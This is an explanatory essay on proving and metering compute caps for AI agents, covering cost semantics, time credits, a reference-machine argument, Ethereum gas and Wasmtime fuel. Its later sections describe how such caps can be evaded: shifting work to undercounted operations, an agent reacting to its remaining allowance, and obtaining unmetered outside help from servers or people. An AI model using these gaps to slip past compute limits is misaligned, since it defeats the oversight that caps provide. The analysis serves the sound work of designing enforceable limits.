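A proof made before a program runs starts from a cost semantics, which defines a programming language so that a program's meaning includes the resources it uses as well as its result. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) gives one for a small language, with rules that calculate a program's running time as it executes.

The program below multiplies n weights by n inputs and adds up the products, which is the calculation behind one output of a neural-network layer. The rule counts 1 for each addition, multiplication, comparison, assignment and read from a list, all on numbers of fixed width.

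| Line | Charge each time | Times executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| total := 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i := 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| while i < n, repeat the next two lines | 1 | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| total := total + w[i] × x[i] | 5 | n | 5n |
| i := i + 1 | 2 | n | 2n |

The sum is 8n + 3, because whenever the program reaches the test with i = k, it has used exactly 8k + 2. This is true at the start, after two assignments, and each pass through the loop adds 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. The last test, at i = n, adds 1. The program can therefore handle up to 124 weights under a cap of 1,000.

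The usual FLOP count for the same program is 2n, because it includes only the multiplication and addition in the fourth line. Both rules are valid cost semantics, but a proof under one can't be applied to a cap that uses the other until someone relates the two rules.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Iris is a framework for proofs about programs that a computer can check. In *Time Credits and Time Receipts in Iris*, Mével, Jourdan and Pottier (2019) added time credits, each of which permits the program to execute one step. The proof starts with a fixed number of credits and uses one for each step. It can divide credits among parts of the program but can't copy them. If a proof starts with 35 credits, the program can't take more than 35 steps, which is the limit the example needs for four weights.

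With time receipts, by contrast, each step produces a receipt, so a proof can show that some event requires at least a certain number of steps. A 64-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by at most one per step can't overflow in fewer than 2^64 steps, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If a compute cap keeps every run shorter than that, the rest of the proof can ignore overflow. A cap of 10^26 steps would be too high for this proof but low enough for a 128-bit counter.

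Researchers have applied credits to realistic programs. In *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018), software works through a merge sort, checking that enough credits remain for each command and subtracting them. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) extends the method to parallel programs. When a task splits in two, the proof has to divide the work credits between the new tasks. Span credits limit the longest chain of steps (the depth), so the proof doesn't have to divide them in this way. A cap on total operations corresponds to the work credits.

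Niu, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *A cost-aware logical framework*, take another approach. In their language, calf, a programmer writes step^c to charge c at a particular point. A calculation e costs c if one can prove the equation

e = step^c(ret(a))

which means that running e is the same as charging c and returning the answer a. For the example with four weights, c is 35. The language also has a mode that ignores charges. Insertion sort and merge sort are equal in that mode because they return the same sorted list, but they are unequal outside it. Using the proof assistant Agda, Niu and colleagues verified a bound on the arithmetic operations in Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, and bounds on the comparisons in merge sort, both sequential and parallel.

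Such a bound depends entirely on which operations the programmer chose to count. The merge sort proof counts comparisons but not copying, which is standard for sorting, but the same omission in a cap would create a loophole.

The calf framework hides cost from programs, so a program's output can't depend on its cost. *A metalanguage for cost-aware denotational semantics* (2022) explains that older frameworks represented a program as a cost paired with an answer, so another program could read the cost and act on it. *Decalf* (Grodin and Sterling, 2023) describes calf's successor, which covers programs that make random choices. In this framework, the bound on a program's cost is itself a program.

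### The reference-machine argument

These proofs concern programs in a single language, while an AI developer may use several kinds of chip and replace them every few years. To avoid needing a new proof for each chip, a regulator could state the cap as a number of steps on one fixed, fully specified machine, called a reference machine. A suitable choice would be a random access machine in which each step adds, multiplies, compares or copies numbers of at most 32 bits.

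Each operation on a real device then needs a conversion factor, the number of reference steps that the rule charges for it. The factor must be at least the number of steps the reference machine needs to simulate the operation, whatever data it involves. If the total charge is at most B, the reference machine could compute the same result in at most B steps:

1. The reference machine starts with a copy of everything in the devices' memory.
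2. It simulates the first operation in at most c(o₁) steps, after which its copy matches the devices' memory again.
3. It does the same for every later operation. At the end it has the same result, after at most c(o₁) + … + c(oₙ) steps, which is at most B.

Therefore, no system under the cap can complete a task that takes the reference machine more than B steps from the same starting point.

The argument works only if the factors cover the whole simulation, including finding numbers in memory, rounding them as the device does and keeping track of the next instruction. Every device that contributes needs a meter, and moving data between devices counts as an operation. When devices work in parallel, the reference machine simulates their operations one at a time, in an order that gives the same result. If a device uses random numbers, the reference machine must receive the same numbers. The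 argument doesn't cover quantum gates, which need a separate rule.

Suppose an agent uses an ordinary processor and an accelerator that multiplies 16 × 16 matrices in one instruction. The cap is 10^12 reference steps, and engineers have proved the simulation overheads in the second column.

| Operation | Reference steps, at most | Number executed | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instruction | 12 | 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
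| Matrix instruction | 20,000 | 4 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Moving a number between devices | 2 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |

The total is 9.4 × 10^11, so the run is legal, and the reference machine could reproduce it within the cap.

Now suppose the regulator counts each matrix instruction as only 1,000 steps. A developer could execute a billion of them under the cap, and the reference machine might need 2 × 10^13 steps to do the same computation, twenty times the cap. Counting every other operation correctly doesn't prevent this, because the developer can move most of the work to the undercounted one. If the regulator knows that no operation is undercounted by more than a factor of 20, a weaker guarantee still holds, with 20B in place of B.

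Overcounting does not break the guarantee. If the factor for processor instructions were 60 instead of 12, the same run would count as 1.42 × 10^12, and the meter would stop it before the end. The developer would lose a run that the reference machine could have completed within the cap.

Because of this asymmetry, nobody has to find the fastest possible simulation. Any simulation with a proven running time gives a safe factor, and a faster one only reduces how much computation the cap rules out unnecessarily. But with factors based on simulating an H100 transistor by transistor, a cap of 10^26 reference steps would allow fewer than 10^21 FP16 operations. Factors based on simulating the arithmetic directly would allow far more.

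### Gas and fuel

Ethereum, a blockchain, has enforced caps on individual programs since 2015. Many computers run the same programs and have to agree on the results, so Ethereum defines a virtual machine and specifies how much "gas" each instruction uses. Whoever submits a program sets a gas limit. If the program runs out of gas, the network cancels its changes but still charges the fee.

*EIP-7904* (Glen, Glen and Silva, 2025) assigns each operation an amount of gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. Loading a constant uses 3 gas, adding two numbers uses 3 and multiplying them uses 5. Calculating (2 + 3) × 4 takes three loads, an addition and a multiplication, so it uses 17 gas on any computer. Ethereum needs no conversion factors because real computers all simulate the same virtual machine, which serves as the reference machine. Training a large model inside such a virtual machine would be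 far too slow, so a cap on AI has to meter real devices and convert their counts.

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for browsers and servers, has a simpler unit. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, can give the code an allowance of "fuel". A contributor explained that nearly every instruction uses one unit of fuel, and that this count is the only quantity that stays the same across runs and processors (Bytecode Alliance, 2022). In a later thread, another developer warned that fuel is not an accurate measure of the instructions a processor executes (Bytecode Alliance, 2024).

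Wasmtime also offers a time-based limit. According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, this slows programs by only about 10 per cent, less than fuel does, but it may stop the same program at a different point each time, or not at all. A proof that covers every run therefore needs fuel. Counting the same amount of fuel for every instruction is safe only if each instruction does a bounded amount of work. WebAssembly has an instruction that copies a block of memory of any length, so a cap would have to count fuel for that instruction according to the length copied.

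### Gas prices and running time

Ethereum's gas prices were meant to track running time, but they often haven't. Yang, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism*, report that the original prices assumed about one microsecond per unit of gas on a single unidentified computer. They replayed more than two million blocks of transactions on a powerful server. The instruction that looks up who started a transaction took 0.3 microseconds per unit of gas, while the one that looks up an earlier block averaged 34 microseconds, with a median of 0.11. The time probably depended on whether the data was already in fast memory, and no fixed price can fit both cases.

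Ethereum has changed its prices several times. Sobczak, Moraczyński and Maceo (2025), in *EIP-7883*, argued that modular exponentiation, an operation used in cryptography, was sometimes priced too low for the resources it took. The resulting change roughly tripled the price, according to Silva (2025) in *EVM resources and gas costs*. It was part of an upgrade scheduled for 3 December 2025 (Ethereum Foundation, *Checkpoint 7*, 2025).

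The next round of measurements shows how quickly a time-based price can become outdated. In *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904*, Silva (2026) compared five programs that run Ethereum's virtual machine, testing them on identical hardware over 237,733 runs. The target was 60 million gas per second. On multiplication, the slowest program processed 28 million and the next slowest 148 million. Silva proposed raising the prices of 12 operations on which at least two programs were slow, and left another 28 for the programs' developers to speed up.

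By June the developers had made their software much faster. *EVM Compute Repricing* found that all 74 tested operations ran above 100 million gas per second. One of Silva's 12 candidates for a price rise multiplies two numbers and takes the remainder after division by a third. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *New gas proposal* (2026) suggested halving that operation's price instead, from 8 gas to 4. Ethereum's developers neither raised nor halved it. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) called the compute changes unnecessary, and the list that Silva and Dietrichs maintain in *EIP-8007* (2025) leaves those prices unchanged. Pricing operations in reference steps would have avoided this debate, because faster software doesn't change how many steps a given simulation takes.

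*Throughput loss of repricing* calculates how much throughput is lost when gas charges are kept too high. At 100 million gas per second, the charge for an instruction that takes 20 nanoseconds should be 2 gas. If the charge is 5 gas, a block full of such instructions reaches the gas limit after using only 40 per cent of the available time.

Storage prices are going up instead. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that developers last adjusted them in 2021 and that the stored data has grown a lot since. Creating a storage entry will cost 97,920 gas, up from 20,000, and will be counted on a separate meter. Chowdhary's *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the new prices are due to take effect on a test network on 15 December 2026.

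The Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions with the new gas charges. Most were unaffected, and some would succeed with a higher gas limit, but a few failed even with one. The programs involved in these failures typically contain fixed gas amounts or check how much gas is left to decide what to do. Calf rules out the second kind because a program's behaviour in Calf can't depend on how much computation is counted. An AI agent that can read its remaining allowance might also behave differently after a change in conversion factors, so a proof about its behaviour would have to assume fixed factors as well as a fixed cap.

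A single price list also fits some workloads better than others. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) compared Ethereum with Base, a cheaper network with the same instructions and relative prices. In 2025, writing to storage used 35 per cent of the gas for executing instructions on Ethereum, while reading and computing dominated on Base. Base's permanent data grew by 435 GB and Ethereum's by 30 GB. Heimbach and Babel conclude that different resources need separate prices that can adjust. A changing mix of operations does less harm to a cap in reference steps, because each operation's charge already covers its worst case.

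They also found that small differences in the stored data changed the gas estimates for 46 per cent of transactions on Base and 14 per cent on Ethereum. A forecast of the cost can therefore be wrong even when the meter and the prices are exact.

Gas could still support a proof about reference steps if one multiplied all the prices by a large enough constant. Ethereum's virtual machine works with 256-bit numbers. On a reference machine with 32-bit numbers, adding two 256-bit numbers takes eight additions plus carries, and multiplying them by long multiplication takes 36 multiplications and many additions. The gas prices, 3 for an addition and 5 for a multiplication, are lower than these step counts. If a factor of 100 were enough for every instruction, a limit of 30 million gas would guarantee at most 3 billion reference steps.

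### The best program for a given machine

People who want to rely on a cap usually care about what an agent can achieve, which depends on its program as well as on its number of steps. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined the best an agent can do on a particular machine. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action, but working out that action takes time that no real machine has. They therefore look for the best program instead:

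l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the expected value of the outcome when M runs l in E. An agent that runs l_opt is bounded-optimal.

The best program depends on the machine. Three decision procedures in their paper have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the second is best. On a machine twice as fast, the third finishes in 3.5 seconds and becomes the best. A proof that a capped agent can't score above 0.5 therefore holds only for the slower machine.

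With a cap of B reference steps, we can define one ceiling for all devices, the highest value that any reference program can reach in B steps. By the reference-machine argument, no agent under the cap can exceed this ceiling, provided that value depends only on the agent's outputs and not on when they arrive. The ceiling may not hold in a chess game with a clock, because speed matters there too and a cap on total steps doesn't limit speed.

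Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. In other words, l may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but only by a constant factor.

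They use this to build a program for tasks with an unknown deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer. To match the best program for a deadline of t seconds, it must finish a program designed for at least t seconds. The first such program has a deadline below 2t seconds, and running every program up to and including it takes less than 4t seconds, so a machine four times as fast can always do this within t seconds.

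Disputes over constant factors, such as whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, don't affect whether a program meets the looser standard, but a cap needs an actual value for k. If someone had a program l with a known k, its worst result on kM would be a ceiling on the worst result of every program on M, at least for environments more complex than n₀. Nobody has such a program for the open-ended tasks that AI agents do.

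### Stored knowledge and outside help

The reference machine in the argument starts with a copy of the devices' memory, including the model's weights. Suppose an agent may use 10^15 steps per task, and its training data contained the two factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. A model with 100 billion parameters could output those factors in about 10^14 operations, although finding them from scratch would take around 10^33 by the best classical methods. The guarantee still holds, because the reference machine could output them from the same weights. A proof that a task takes more than B steps must therefore allow for a machine that starts with those weights. Counting the computation used in training as well would help only partly, since the training data contains results that other people and machines computed earlier.

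Outside help causes a similar problem. If the agent sends a question to a server without a meter, the answer arrives as an input, and the agent's meter counts only the computation used to read it. Wasmtime's fuel has the same limitation, because it doesn't count work that the surrounding system does when a program calls it. A regulator can try to meter such calls, but the agent can also get help from a person.

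The guarantee therefore has to be that the reference machine can produce the agent's output in at most B steps when given the same weights and the same outside answers as the agent.
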